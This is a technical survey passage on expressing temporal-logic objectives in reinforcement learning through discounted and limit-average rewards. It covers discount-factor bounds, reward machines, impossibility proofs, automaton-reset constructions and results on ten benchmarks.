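These enormous numbers are largely unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an MDP in which each attempt at a task carries a penalty of 2W − 1 (with signs arranged for an agent that maximises reward). An attempt succeeds only if n − 1 steps in a row go well, each with probability 1/M, and after that the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. (Adding a constant to all rewards brings them within the limit W.) Trying is worthwhile only if the distant reward, weighted by the success probability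 of 1/Mⁿ⁻¹, outweighs the penalty, which requires 1/ρ to be at least (2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹. For M = 10 and W = 1, the bounds on 1/ρ compare as follows.

| States, n | Needed in the hard example | Always enough (Allamigeon and colleagues) | Always enough (Gaubert and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁴ | 8 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹² | 8.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 20 | 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁵⁸ |

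The 2025 bound grows roughly as M²ⁿ⁻¹ and the new one as Mⁿ⁻¹, which matches the hard example. The remaining gap comes mostly from C(n), and it is not known whether it can be closed. In the hard example, the agent needs the same γ even if it only has to be average-optimal, because trying forever has a long-run average reward of 1 and never trying has an average of 0.

In typical environments, the discount factor may not need to be nearly as close to one as in the worst case. The environment with the gamble and the patient action has four states, and for p = 0.9 and q = 0.01 the common denominator is 100. The general bound on 1/ρ is then 40 million, while the exact threshold is 900. For a temporal objective, however, n counts the states of the product MDP, so the automaton's memory increases the exponent. The corridor with its three-state counter has eight reachable states and M = 10, which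 gives a bound of about 5 billion.

If all transitions are certain (M = 1), the bounds are much lower. For fixed W, the logarithm of 1/ρ needs to grow no faster than in proportion to √n · log n. Allamigeon and colleagues also construct deterministic examples, for infinitely many n, in which it must grow at least in proportion to (n log n)^(1/3). Gaubert and colleagues had already obtained the order √n · log n, but one of their two derivations relied on a theorem about algebraic numbers whose published statement lacked a condition. Allamigeon and colleagues repair that derivation. Average optimality alone is less demanding in deterministic environments, where a 1/ρ of order Wn³ is enough. With 100 states and W = 1, any 1/ρ above 666,600 is enough.

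### Why the precision of P matters

No bound can depend on n and W alone. In the hard example with two states and W = 1, each attempt gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 1/M, and the exact threshold for 1/ρ is M. As M grows, the required γ approaches 1, even though n and W stay fixed.

This also explains why the explicit bounds do not contradict the theorem that discounted reward cannot express reachability. In that proof, the probabilities for which a given γ fails are very close to 0 and 1, and fractions closer to 0 or 1 need larger denominators. If the designer knows that M is at most 100, for example, there are only finitely many possible transition functions for a given set of states and actions, so the designer can choose a γ that works for all of them without knowing which one is correct. Allamigeon and colleagues note that estimating P from observed frequencies naturally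 gives a common denominator. But this is the denominator of the estimates, and the true probabilities may not share it.

### What a discount factor near 1 costs

Even when a designer can calculate a sufficient γ, using it may be impractical. Value iteration, a standard planning method, updates the value of each state from the values of its successors in rounds, and each round multiplies the error bound by γ. Halving this bound takes about 69 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about 693,000 at γ = 0.999999. The number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

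Learning from samples is even more demanding. Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods whose complexity grows as the cube of 1/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 then multiplies the complexity by a million. For the ten-state bound of 1.8 × 10¹², the cube is about 6 × 10³⁶. A learner could instead raise γ gradually, but it would still need a rule for when to stop. For the twenty-state example, even storing γ is a problem, because the largest number below 1 in standard double precision is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶.

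A planner who knows P can avoid choosing a value for γ by treating it as a symbol and comparing policies by their expansions in powers of 1 − γ. Gaubert and colleagues point out that this method can take exponential time even in deterministic games, and that their thresholds for γ are too close to 1 to give a fast general algorithm for finding Blackwell-optimal policies.

Another option is to discount the logic itself. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of LTL in which "eventually b" is worth λᵏ if b first holds at step k, and "always b" is worth 1 − λᵏ if b first fails at step k. The paper translates formulas into discounted reward machines when all operators share the same λ. The agent then optimises exactly what the formula specifies, but the formula has a different meaning than in ordinary LTL. At λ = 0.99,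 a run in which b holds for the first 1,000 steps and never again scores 0.99996 on "always eventually b", while a run in which b holds at every hundredth step forever, starting at step 99, scores only 0.37.

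## What a long-run average can and cannot see

Limit-average reward has no discount factor, so a designer does not have to find a γ close enough to 1. Waiting for a finite time also doesn't lower the limit average, because no finite stretch of rewards affects it. If rewards are at most R in absolute value, replacing the first k of them changes the average of the first n by at most 2kR/n, which goes to zero as n grows. A robot that receives a reward of 1 per step for a million steps and 0 from then on has a running average of 0.5 after two million steps and 0.001 after a billion, and its limit average is 0.

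Inserting or deleting finitely many rewards at the start doesn't change the limit average either, a property called prefix independence. Recurrence (□◇b) and persistence (◇□b) are also prefix-independent, but reachability (◇b) and safety (□b) are not. With label-only reward machines, however, limit-average reward is well suited to reachability and safety but not to recurrence and persistence, the reverse of what prefix independence might suggest.

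### Events that happen only once

An ordinary reward function has no memory, so under the limit-average criterion it cannot reward an event that happens once. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The environment has two states, s₀ (the road) and s₁ (the station). In s₀, action a leaves the car where it is and action b takes it to the station, from which it can drive back. All transitions are deterministic and known to the designer.

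For any ordinary reward function, let x be the reward for idling in s₀. A car that visits the station once and then idles forever has an average reward of x, as does a car that idles from the start. If the first car is optimal, x is the highest possible average, so the second car is optimal too, even though it never visits the station. Raising the reward for the trip does not help. Once a round trip gives more reward per step than idling, the optimal car drives back and forth forever.

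Subramani and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared how ordinary discounted reward, ordinary limit-average reward and LTL can rank memoryless policies. Each of the three fails to produce some ranking that the other two can produce. Three small environments are enough to show this:

- **A fork.** The agent goes through either s_A or s_B and then stays in s_C forever. The desired ranking puts the route through s_A first. Under limit-average reward the routes tie, because both end with the same repeated reward. A discounted reward of 1 for entering s_A gives the right ranking, and so does the formula "eventually s_A".
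- **Three loops.** There is one state with three actions, and the desired ranking puts "always A" above "always B" and "always B" above "always C". Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 produce it under both reward criteria. Each of these policies produces a single run, on which an LTL formula is either true or false, so LTL can separate them into at most two levels.
- **A door that locks.** The agent can stay in s₀ or move to a state that it can never leave. The desired ranking puts "always stay" first and all policies that leave with some probability α > 0 per step in a tie below it. "Always s₀" produces this ranking. So does a limit-average reward of 1 for each step in s₀, because an agent that leaves spends only 1/α steps there on average, which gives a long-run average of 0.

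Discounted reward fails in the third environment because, as explained for the corridor, its values change continuously with the policy. With a reward of 1 per step in s₀ and γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 100, and leaving with probability 0.0001 per step is worth about 99.

| Ranking | Discounted | Limit average | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route above the other | yes | no | yes |
| Three loops in order | yes | yes | no |
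| Staying above every policy that leaves, with those tied | no | yes | yes |

The limit average can therefore jump when a probability moves away from 0, as a satisfaction probability can. The limit average fails at the fork only because the reward does not depend on the agent's route. A reward machine could record the route and give a reward of 1 per step in s_C only if the agent came through s_A.

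### Turning an event into a permanent reward

The label-only machine that Alur and colleagues use for reachability moves permanently to its second state at the first b and from then on gives a reward of 1 per step. If b first occurs at step T, the average over the first n steps is about (n − T)/n, which tends to 1 as n grows, however large T is. The expected average therefore equals the probability of reaching b, and the reversed machine does the same for safety.

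*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses the same equality for environments where the agent can never leave the target states. If each step in a target state earns 1, the average reward equals the probability of reaching a target. With the machine's second state, the equality holds for any target, because the reward continues even if the agent leaves.

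The three-state counter from the petrol-station task works equally well, with an average of 1 if b holds exactly once and 0 otherwise. More generally, if a deterministic automaton for an objective can never return to a state it has left, every run eventually stays in one state. A machine that gives a reward of 1 per step in accepting states and 0 elsewhere then has an average of 1 if the run satisfies the objective and 0 otherwise.

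The machines defined by Alur and colleagues read the label of each state that the agent enters, so they never read the label of the initial state. For reachability and safety this cannot make a wrong policy optimal, because every policy satisfies ◇b if b holds at the start, and no policy satisfies □b if b fails at the start. The counter does need the initial label, so the environment should start in an unlabelled state.

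### How often, or whether it ever stops

The two-state automaton for recurrence can switch between *on* and *off* forever, so the method above does not apply. The obvious reward is 1 for each step at which b holds. The limit average is the long-run fraction of such steps, but recurrence requires only that b holds infinitely often. The following behaviours show the difference.

| Behaviour | Average reward | Probability of recurrence | Probability of persistence |
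|---|---|---|---|
| b at every 100th step, for certain | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| b at every step with probability 0.5, otherwise never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b at all but every 100th step, for certain | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| b at every step with probability 0.98, otherwise never | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An agent that wants recurrence should prefer a guaranteed visit every 100th step to a coin flip between visiting at every step and never visiting, yet the coin flip has fifty times the average reward. An agent that wants persistence should prefer a 0.98 chance of having b forever to a policy under which b fails every 100th step. That policy never satisfies the objective, but its average reward is slightly higher.

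Choosing different rewards for b and "not b" does not change this. If each step with b gives a reward of x and every other step gives y, the average is y + (x − y)f, where f is the fraction of steps with b. As long as x is greater than y, policies with a higher expected f rank higher. For example, with a penalty of 100 for each failure of b and no other rewards, the policy with regular failures averages −1, while the one that has b forever with probability 0.98 averages −2.

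Machines with memory can measure more complicated frequencies, but still only frequencies. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) studies automata with a number on each move, which are the same as label-only reward machines. It proves that for any such machine whose rewards are all rational numbers between 0 and 1, there is another that gives only 0 or 1 and matches its limit average on every run. The new machine stores any reward not yet given in its state. For example, instead of giving 1/3 for each visit, it gives 1 at every third visit. After n steps the two running averages differ by at most 1/n, so they have the same limit.

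In an example from Wagner and colleagues, maximizing the frequency of visits does not maximize the probability of recurrence. One action leads with probability 1/2 to a target state where the agent stays forever, and otherwise to failure. Another leads to a waiting state. Each attempt from there reaches a second target with probability β, and the agent then returns to the waiting state. At β = 0, the best probability of recurrence is 1/2. Any β above 0 raises it to 1, because the agent can keep trying forever. But if each visit to a target earns 1, the second action's average reward per step is only β/(1 + β), about 0.0099 at β = 0.01. This is less than the first action's average of 1/2 for every β below 1, so an agent maximizing average reward chooses the first action, which fails half the time.

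A larger reward for the second target would correct this for any particular β, but the designer does not know β. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses a similar environment to prove that no ordinary reward function works for all transition probabilities, even one designed for these specific states and actions. In that environment, action a leads from s₀ with probability p₁ to a target where the agent stays forever, and otherwise to a dead end. Action b keeps the agent in s₀ with probability p₂, and otherwise takes it to a second target and then back to s₀.

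Let x be the reward for staying in the first target and y the reward for staying in s₀. If both probabilities are 1, always choosing a satisfies recurrence and always choosing b does not, so x must be greater than y. If both probabilities are slightly lower than 1, the average reward for a stays close to x, and the average for b stays close to y because visits to the second target are rare. Action a therefore still has the higher average reward, even though it now fails with probability 1 − p₁ and b satisfies recurrence with probability 1.

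This conflict arises only when the agent faces an irreversible choice. In a communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other, Kazemi and colleagues note that absolute liveness objectives are satisfiable with probability either 0 or 1. For recurrence, the probability is 1 whenever some state has the label b, because the agent can always return to that state. A reward of 1 per visit then works. Runs with finitely many visits average 0, so a policy that allows them with positive probability earns less than one that always keeps returning at the best possible rate.

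The same reward fails for persistence even in the corridor, which is a communicating MDP. Suppose a robot stays on its charger except for short trips that begin around steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The trips take up a vanishing share of time, so the average is 1, the highest possible. But the trips never stop, so the robot violates persistence with probability 1. No other ordinary reward function fixes this, because such rare trips leave the average unchanged however large the penalty per trip.

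### Thresholds on the average of a single run

As with discounted reward, a designer could define success by a threshold, so that a run succeeds if its average is at least c. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the resulting sets of runs are incomparable with the ω-regular objectives, meaning each family contains sets the other does not.

No threshold can capture recurrence, the ω-regular objective that b holds infinitely often. Suppose some label-only machine gave a long-run average of at least c to exactly the runs that satisfy recurrence. A run that ends up repeating a loop without b violates recurrence, so every such loop must have an average below c. Only finitely many of these loops repeat no state before the end, so the highest average among them is also below c. Now let b hold only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The machine spends almost all of its time in loops without b, so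 the run's average is below c even though the run satisfies recurrence. A strict threshold, "more than c", fails for the same reason.

A long-run average can also express objectives that no finite automaton can recognise. One example is the set of runs in which b holds for a long-run fraction of 1 of all steps. A machine that gives a reward of 1 per b captures this set with the threshold c = 1. A finite automaton for the same set would have to accept a run in which b fails only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A Büchi automaton that accepts this run visits some accepting state infinitely often, so we can pick two visits with a failure between them and repeat the labels from that stretch forever. The automaton also accepts the new run, although b now fails at a fixed positive rate. LTL therefore cannot in general express limits on a long-run failure rate, which Chatterjee and colleagues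 mention as a use for average scores.

A threshold c is isolated if no run has an average within some margin ε of c. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a deterministic machine with an isolated threshold always defines an ω-regular objective. In a part of the machine where every state can reach every other, a run can mix loops to achieve any average between those of the worst and best loops. If c is isolated, it must lie above or below this whole range, so the part in which a run settles determines whether the run meets the threshold. The two-state machine for reachability has an isolated threshold at 1/2, since its averages are all 0 or 1.

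### More memory for labels does not help

A larger machine can make frequency matter less, over a limited range, to an agent that maximises its expected average. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at each step if b has occurred within the last 100 steps. A run with b at every 100th step then has the same average as a run with b at every step, which is 1. But if b occurs only at every 10,000th step, the average is 0.01 again, and the agent prefers any gamble with a probability above 0.01 of b at every step to that run.

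Alur and colleagues prove that every label-only machine has this weakness. Given any such machine, they build an environment in which some reward-optimal policy does not maximise the probability of recurrence. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ignore machine states that no label sequence can reach. A loop in the machine is positive if it reads b at every step and negative if it never reads b.

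1. **Compare constant b with no b.** Build an environment with two actions, one of which drives the machine into a positive loop forever and the other into a negative loop forever. The first satisfies recurrence with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. If the machine works, the positive loop must have the higher average. This holds for every such pair of loops, and there are finitely many pairs, so some ε > 0 separates the average of every positive loop from that of every negative loop.
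2. **Find a negative loop that b can interrupt.** Follow the machine into a set of states that it can never leave and in which each state can reach every other. Feed it labels without b until a state u repeats. This gives a negative loop of some length k. From u, feed it one b and then whatever labels lead back to u. This gives a detour of some length k′.
3. **Make b rare.** Repeat the negative loop m times, take the detour once, and continue in this way forever. Since rewards are at most 1, the average exceeds that of the negative loop by at most k′/(mk + k′). Choose m so large that this is at most ε/2. The run contains infinitely many b's, but its average is at least ε/2 below that of any positive loop.
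4. **Offer a gamble.** In a new environment, one action produces this run for certain. The other leads to a positive loop with probability p and to a dead end without b otherwise. If 1 − p is at most ε/4, the gamble's average is still at least ε/4 higher, so a reward-optimal agent takes it. It then satisfies recurrence with probability p < 1, although the other action would have satisfied it with probability 1.

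For the machine with the 100-step window, positive loops average 1 and the negative loop averages 0, so ε is 1. The negative loop takes one step and the detour takes 101. With m = 101, b occurs once every 202 steps and the average is 100/202, or about 0.495. A gamble with p = 0.75 earns more, 0.75, so the agent accepts an avoidable 25% chance of failure.

A similar argument rules out label-only machines for persistence. The first step is unchanged, because a run with constant b satisfies persistence and a run with no b violates it. The second step uses a positive loop and a detour that contains a failure of b. A run that keeps taking the detour violates persistence, but if the detours are rare enough, its average is as close to the positive loop's as we like. The alternative is a gamble that leads to the same positive loop with probability 1/2 and to a dead end without b otherwise. The gamble's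 average is lower by at least ε/2, so the agent chooses the run with endless failures and satisfies persistence with probability 0 instead of 1/2.

These proofs depend on choosing the machine before the environment, which then needs enough states to produce a stretch without b that is long for that machine. With the 100-step window, a deterministic cycle of 202 steps requires 202 states. The argument does not apply if the designer knows the states, actions and labels before building the machine, so Alur and colleagues left that case open. An ordinary reward function fails even with this knowledge, as the environment with p₁ and p₂ shows. But the translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* succeeds with machines that remember which transitions the agent has already seen.

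## How memory of the environment lets average reward express every ω-regular objective

A record of past transitions shows whether a run has settled in an accepting end component. The machines in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* give reward based on such a record, and the paper's main theorem is that this works for every ω-regular objective under limit-average reward. The construction is easier to follow if we first assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

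### If the designer knows the possible transitions

Whether a set of states is an end component depends only on which transitions have positive probability. The designer can therefore build the product of the environment and a Rabin automaton and find its accepting end components without knowing the exact probabilities. To satisfy the objective, the run has to settle in one of these components, so an obvious reward is 1 for each step inside any of them and 0 for every other step.

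This reward fails even in a product with two states. In s₀, action b keeps the agent where it is and action a takes it to s₁, from which it always returns to s₀. The objective is to visit s₁ infinitely often. The two states form an accepting end component, so every step earns 1. But an agent that chooses b forever also earns 1 per step without ever visiting s₁. The accepting component contains a smaller end component, s₀ with action b, that is not accepting.

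The remedy is to give reward only in accepting simple end components, where "simple" means that each state has a single action. In the example, the only such component consists of both states with action a. An agent that follows the actions of a simple component almost surely visits all of the component's states infinitely often, because it has no choices that could confine it to a smaller part.

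The designer lists enough of these components to cover every state that belongs to one. In a state that belongs to several, the machine prescribes the action of the component that comes first in the list. The reward machine has the states of the automaton and one additional sink state:

- Each step that begins in a listed component earns 1, and every other step earns 0.
- If the agent is in a listed component and takes any action other than the prescribed one, the machine moves to the sink. It stays there forever and gives no more rewards.

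In the two-state example, an agent that chooses b in s₀ now earns 1 for that step and nothing afterwards, so its average is 0.

The corridor task, where the robot must spend exactly one step on the charger, has two accepting simple components, both with the count at *one*. The first is cell 1 with the action left. The second is cells 1 and 2, with right in cell 1 and left in cell 2. If the designer lists them in this order, the machine prescribes left in both cells. A robot that gets off the charger without slipping earns 1 per step from then on if it drives to cell 1 and stays there. The best average is therefore 0.9, which is also the best satisfaction probability.

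The earlier machine for a known P had to specify the best route to an accepting component, so the designer needed P to build it. This machine prescribes nothing until the robot is in a listed component, so the designer no longer needs P, and a robot that waits for one step at the start can still average 0.9. The agent has to find the best route itself, and the permanent reward at the end makes that route optimal.

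It is unclear whether a designer can always find, in polynomial time, a list that covers every such state, so the paper also gives a polynomial-time version. In this version, the designer computes the largest accepting end components and picks one simple component inside each. An agent that enters a large component outside its simple component can first travel to the simple one, because a finite delay does not lower a limit average.

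### If the agent has to discover the transitions

An optimality-preserving translation has to work for every P, so the designer cannot assume that a particular transition is possible. The general machine therefore learns this from the run. It stores the state of the automaton, the set E of product transitions that have occurred so far, and a flag, which is up at the start. For every possible set E, the designer prepares a list of accepting simple components in advance, as if the transitions in E were the only possible ones. After each step, the machine updates its memory:

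- If the transition is new, the machine adds it to E and raises the flag.
- If the transition is already in E, but the agent was in a component on the current list and did not take the prescribed action, the machine lowers the flag.
- In all other cases, the flag stays as it was.

A step earns 1 if it begins with the flag up in a component on the current list. All other steps earn 0.

For example, suppose a car starts on the road and should visit a petrol station exactly once. The automaton counts the car's visits.

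| What the car does | Visits so far | Transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idles on the road | 0 | new | 0 |
| Drives to the station | 0 | new | 0 |
| Drives back to the road | 1 | new | 0 |
| Idles on the road | 1 | new | 0 |
| Idles on the road again | 1 | in E | 1 |
| Drives to the station again | 1 | new | 1 |
| Does anything else | 2 or more | new or in E | 0 |

Idling before the first visit creates a non-accepting loop in E. After the fourth step, E contains a loop with the count at one, which is the only accepting simple component in this product. From then on, each idle step earns 1, so a car that idles forever has an average reward of 1. If the car returns to the station, the count can never go back to one, and the car earns nothing after that trip.

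In this example the flag never falls. It matters when E is incomplete, because a component on the list may then not be a real one. The worn charger, for example, permanently disables the robot with probability ε after each step. Once the robot has stayed there for a step without damage, the charger looks like an accepting simple component, and further steps on it earn 1. When the charger disables the robot, the machine records a new transition that leads out of the component. The component is then removed from the list and the rewards stop, so the average is 0 for every ε above 0, which is correct. Under random stopping, the designer had to choose ζ closer to 1 as ε became smaller.

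The robot may also leave the worn charger in time by a route it has used before. This lowers the flag, because the machine prescribed staying. If the flag could never rise again, the robot would earn nothing at a reliable charger, even though leaving was the right decision. But the first step in a new place is always a new transition, so it raises the flag and the robot can earn rewards again.

### Why the reward-optimal policies are correct

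As explained earlier, a policy that maximizes average reward also maximizes satisfaction probability if no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and if every policy π has a counterpart π′ whose average reward is at least the satisfaction probability of π. This machine meets both conditions in every finite MDP.

Each run has an average reward of either 0 or 1. There are finitely many transitions, so E eventually stops growing. After that the flag can fall but cannot rise, so if it falls, all later rewards are 0. If it stays up and the run enters a listed component, the agent must take the prescribed action at every step. All recorded outcomes of this action lie in the same component, so every later reward is 1. If the run never enters a listed component, all later rewards are 0. A policy's expected average reward is therefore the probability that a run has an average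 of 1.

To show that the average reward is at most the satisfaction probability, consider a run with an average of 1. It can switch between listed components only by moving to an earlier one, so it eventually stays in a single component. The agent repeats the same actions there infinitely often, so almost surely all their possible outcomes have occurred and are in E. The component is therefore a real accepting end component, and the run satisfies the objective because it almost surely visits all the component's states infinitely often.

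Now let π′ follow π until it reaches an accepting simple component of the true product, and then take that component's actions forever. The flag may be down at this point if the agent left an illusory component earlier. But the agent has never been in these states before, so its next transition is new and raises the flag. The agent then takes only one action in each state of the component. Since listed components use only recorded actions, the machine can never prescribe a different action there. Once all of the component's transitions are in E, every step earns 1, so π′ averages 1 on every run that reaches a true accepting simple component. Almost every run of π that satisfies the objective reaches such a component, and π and π′ behave identically until then.

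Nobody can write π′ down without knowing which transitions are possible, but the proof only requires that it exists. The argument also covers policies that are only nearly optimal. If π is within ε of the best average reward, then for every policy ρ

satisfaction(ρ) ≤ reward(ρ′) ≤ reward(π) + ε ≤ satisfaction(π) + ε,

so π is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This is useful because a learner may never find an exactly optimal policy. Alur and colleagues call a reduction with this kind of guarantee robust. They prove that reachability and safety have no robust reduction to discounted reward, even if a program modifies the environment while simulating it.

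The converse is false. In the two-state example, an agent that occasionally repeats b but keeps returning to s₁ satisfies the objective with probability 1, yet its average reward is 0.

### Portability and size

The impossibility theorem for label-only machines does not apply here, because the designer knows the states before building the machine. Consider the cycle of 202 steps with a single b, on which the machine with the 100-step window failed. Within two laps, E contains every transition the agent keeps using. The whole cycle is a component on the list, so each later step earns 1. A gamble that leads to b at every step with probability 0.75 has an average reward of only 0.75, so the agent now prefers the cycle. For a cycle of 2,020 steps, however, the designer has to build another machine with room for ten times as many transitions.

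The machine's memory also grows very quickly. In the corridor with the three-state counter, a product transition consists of a cell, a count, an action and the next cell, which together determine the next count. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 conceivable transitions and 2⁵⁴ possible sets E. With three counts and two flag positions, the machine has about 10¹⁷ states, although most of them can never occur in this corridor. The machine for known transitions has four states. A grid of 100 cells with four actions and the same counter has 120,000 conceivable transitions and 2¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets.

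Running such a machine is easy, since it can store E with one bit per transition. Learning is harder, because a learner that keeps a separate value for each machine state would treat the same cell as a different situation after every discovery. Any prior knowledge helps. For example, if the designer knows that the robot can only move to neighbouring cells, the designer can rule out most of the transitions on the grid.

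The paper reports no experiments, and Palasamudram and colleagues noted in 2026 that the approach had no implementation. Many learning algorithms for average reward also require a communicating MDP, and the product is usually not communicating. For instance, a car that has visited the station twice cannot return to a count of one. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies *multichain* MDPs, in which the agent can get stuck in separate parts with different averages, and breaks the problem down hierarchically.

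### Objectives for a single lifetime

Most learning methods for temporal objectives are episodic, meaning that a program repeatedly resets the environment to its initial state. Kazemi and colleagues study continuing tasks, in which the agent learns during a single unbroken run and irreversible mistakes are especially serious. They assume that the environment is communicating, so that the agent can recover from any mistake there, and they choose objectives that also allow recovery.

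These are the absolute liveness objectives. If a sequence satisfies one, it still does after any finite sequence is added to its front. Equivalently, an objective φ is an absolute liveness objective if at least one sequence satisfies it and it means the same as ◇φ, "eventually φ". No finite beginning can violate such an objective, because the run can always continue with a sequence that satisfies it. Some other objectives also have this property, such as "a at the first step, or eventually b", since b may still come. But if a sequence satisfies that objective only because a holds at the first step, adding a step with neither a nor b to the front makes it fail.

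Reachability is an absolute liveness objective, like recurrence and persistence. "Visit the petrol station exactly once" is not, because it fails if we add another visit at the start of the run. A designer can turn any satisfiable objective φ into an absolute liveness objective by replacing it with ◇φ, but this often changes the task considerably. "Always b" becomes "eventually always b", so a robot may leave the safe zone any finite number of times. "Exactly one visit" becomes "at least one visit, but only finitely many". The replacement suits a robot that must learn from its mistakes during its only run, but not a task where a single mistake is unacceptable.

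The best probability of satisfying such an objective in a communicating MDP is always 0 or 1 because the agent can try again. If some policy succeeds with positive probability, then from the initial state of the product, the agent can reach an accepting end component within some number of steps n with some probability p > 0. If an attempt fails, the agent can return to the initial state of the environment, restart the automaton and try again. The chance of k failures in a row is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, so the agent almost surely succeeds eventually. The failed attempts only add a finite sequence of labels before a satisfying one, so the full sequence still satisfies the objective.

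An individual policy can still satisfy the objective with a probability between 0 and 1. A robot in the corridor that flips a coin and settles either on the charger or in cell 1 satisfies persistence with probability 1/2, though another policy satisfies it with a higher probability.

### Resets of the automaton

The proof lets the agent restart the automaton. An ordinary product does not allow this, so it may fail to be communicating even if the environment is. Kazemi and colleagues give the example "eventually always a, or eventually always not a". Its Büchi automaton has one accepting state for each alternative, with no path between them. An agent that chooses the wrong alternative early in its only run can never explore the right one, however freely it can move in the environment.

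The solution adds an action that returns the automaton to its initial state without changing the environment. The reward machine gives 1 for each accepting transition, a negative reward c for each reset, and 0 for all other steps. The product is now communicating, because from any pair of environment and automaton states, the agent can go to the environment's initial state, reset the automaton, and travel to any other pair reachable from the initial one. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 conference paper by Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, introduced this construction.

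The penalty has to be large enough to stop the agent from collecting rewards for accepting transitions and resetting just before it would fail. Consider the deterministic memoryless policies on the product that reset infinitely often, and let p_min be a lower bound on how frequently they do so in the long run. Kazemi and colleagues prove that any c below −1/p_min works, in three steps:

1. If a policy resets with long-run frequency p, where p is at least p_min, the resets contribute less than −1 to its average, and the other steps contribute at most 1 − p. The average is negative. A policy that never resets has an average of at least 0, so an optimal policy resets only finitely often.
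2. If the best average is 0, no policy can make accepting transitions forever, and every policy is optimal for the objective.
3. If the best average is positive, an optimal policy earns it wherever it settles. If it settled in a worse place with positive probability, it could improve by travelling to a better one. It therefore makes infinitely many accepting transitions with probability 1. The labels after the last reset satisfy the objective, so the whole run does too.

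As with γ and ζ, a suitable value of c depends on the unknown environment. Suppose the objective is "eventually always a, or infinitely often d". One policy reaches d every 10 steps, for an average of 0.1. Another repeats a long circuit on which a fails once per lap. In every 100 steps, it makes 97 accepting transitions and resets the automaton once, just before a fails. With c = −1, its average is 0.96, although it violates the objective. The first policy has the higher average only if the penalty exceeds 87.

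The guarantee also holds only for memoryless policies on the product. With unlimited memory, a robot could again leave its charger at ever longer intervals, resetting the automaton on each trip, and violate persistence while still getting an average reward of 1. The reduction is therefore not an optimality-preserving translation, which would have to prevent such policies from being optimal. This doesn't matter for a learning algorithm that produces only memoryless policies.

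In exchange, the machine has only the same states as the automaton and needs no record of the environment. A program can track the environment and the automaton separately, without building their product. Kazemi and colleagues also force a reset when the automaton can no longer reach an accepting transition, so that the agent wastes less time after a failed attempt.

The method extends to weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. For these MDPs, the objective must also continue to hold when any finite beginning of a run is removed. Recurrence and persistence meet this condition, but reachability does not, because b may occur only in the removed part.

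### Results on ten benchmarks

Kazemi and colleagues tested the reduction with Differential Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run average reward and the value of each action relative to it. Their ten environments have between 4 and 2,592 states, and the largest product has 15,426. They compared the reduction with random stopping and the two-discount scheme, both of which used ordinary Q-learning.

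In the first test, the environment never returned to its initial state. For each method and benchmark, the researchers drew 200 random combinations of parameters and trained an agent for 10 million steps with each. The reset penalty, for example, varied from 1 to 200, and ζ from 0.5 to 0.995. On many benchmarks, every agent trained with the two earlier methods satisfied the objective with probability 0. On every benchmark, at least one agent trained with the new method satisfied the objective with probability 1, though others did not.

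Kazemi and colleagues take these results as support for average reward in continuing tasks. But the test changed both the criterion and the ability to reset the automaton. The earlier methods had no resets, and without them an agent may be unable to explore the whole product in a single run. The test does not show how discounted learning would perform in a product with the same reset actions.

In the second test, the earlier methods could restart the environment, while the new one still learned in a single run. The researchers tuned all parameters by hand and checked that the resulting policies were optimal. The table gives the average learning time over five runs.

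| Benchmark | Product states | Average reward with automaton resets | Random stopping | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 s | 7.09 s | 12.56 s |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 s | 20.23 s | 9.88 s |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 s | 3.88 s | 8.79 s |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 s | 1.81 s | 2.61 s |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 s | 3.91 s | 2.53 s |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 s | 1.12 s | 1.02 s |
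| ishift | 29 | 0.03 s | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 s | 3.45 s | 3.09 s |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 0.03 s | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 s | 3.94 s | 2.33 s |

The new method was the fastest on three benchmarks and tied on one. It was the slowest on the two largest products, taking about five times as long as the others on *doublegrid*. A reset penalty of 1 was enough on eight benchmarks, but the experiments used 2 on *doublegrid* and 150 on *adverse*.

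### Adding a second reward

When the best satisfaction probability is 1, many policies usually achieve it, and a designer may want the one that also maximises a second reward, such as the negative of energy use. Kazemi and colleagues have the agent maximise the satisfaction probability first and then, among the policies that do so, the average of the second reward.

An optimal policy may need unlimited memory. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two states or move between them. Each step of staying in the first state earns 1, and every other step earns 0. The objective is to visit the second state infinitely often. An agent that stays in the first state for k steps between visits averages k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 for k = 198. This average stays below 1 for every fixed k, so only an agent that waits longer and longer between visits can satisfy the objective and reach an average of 1.

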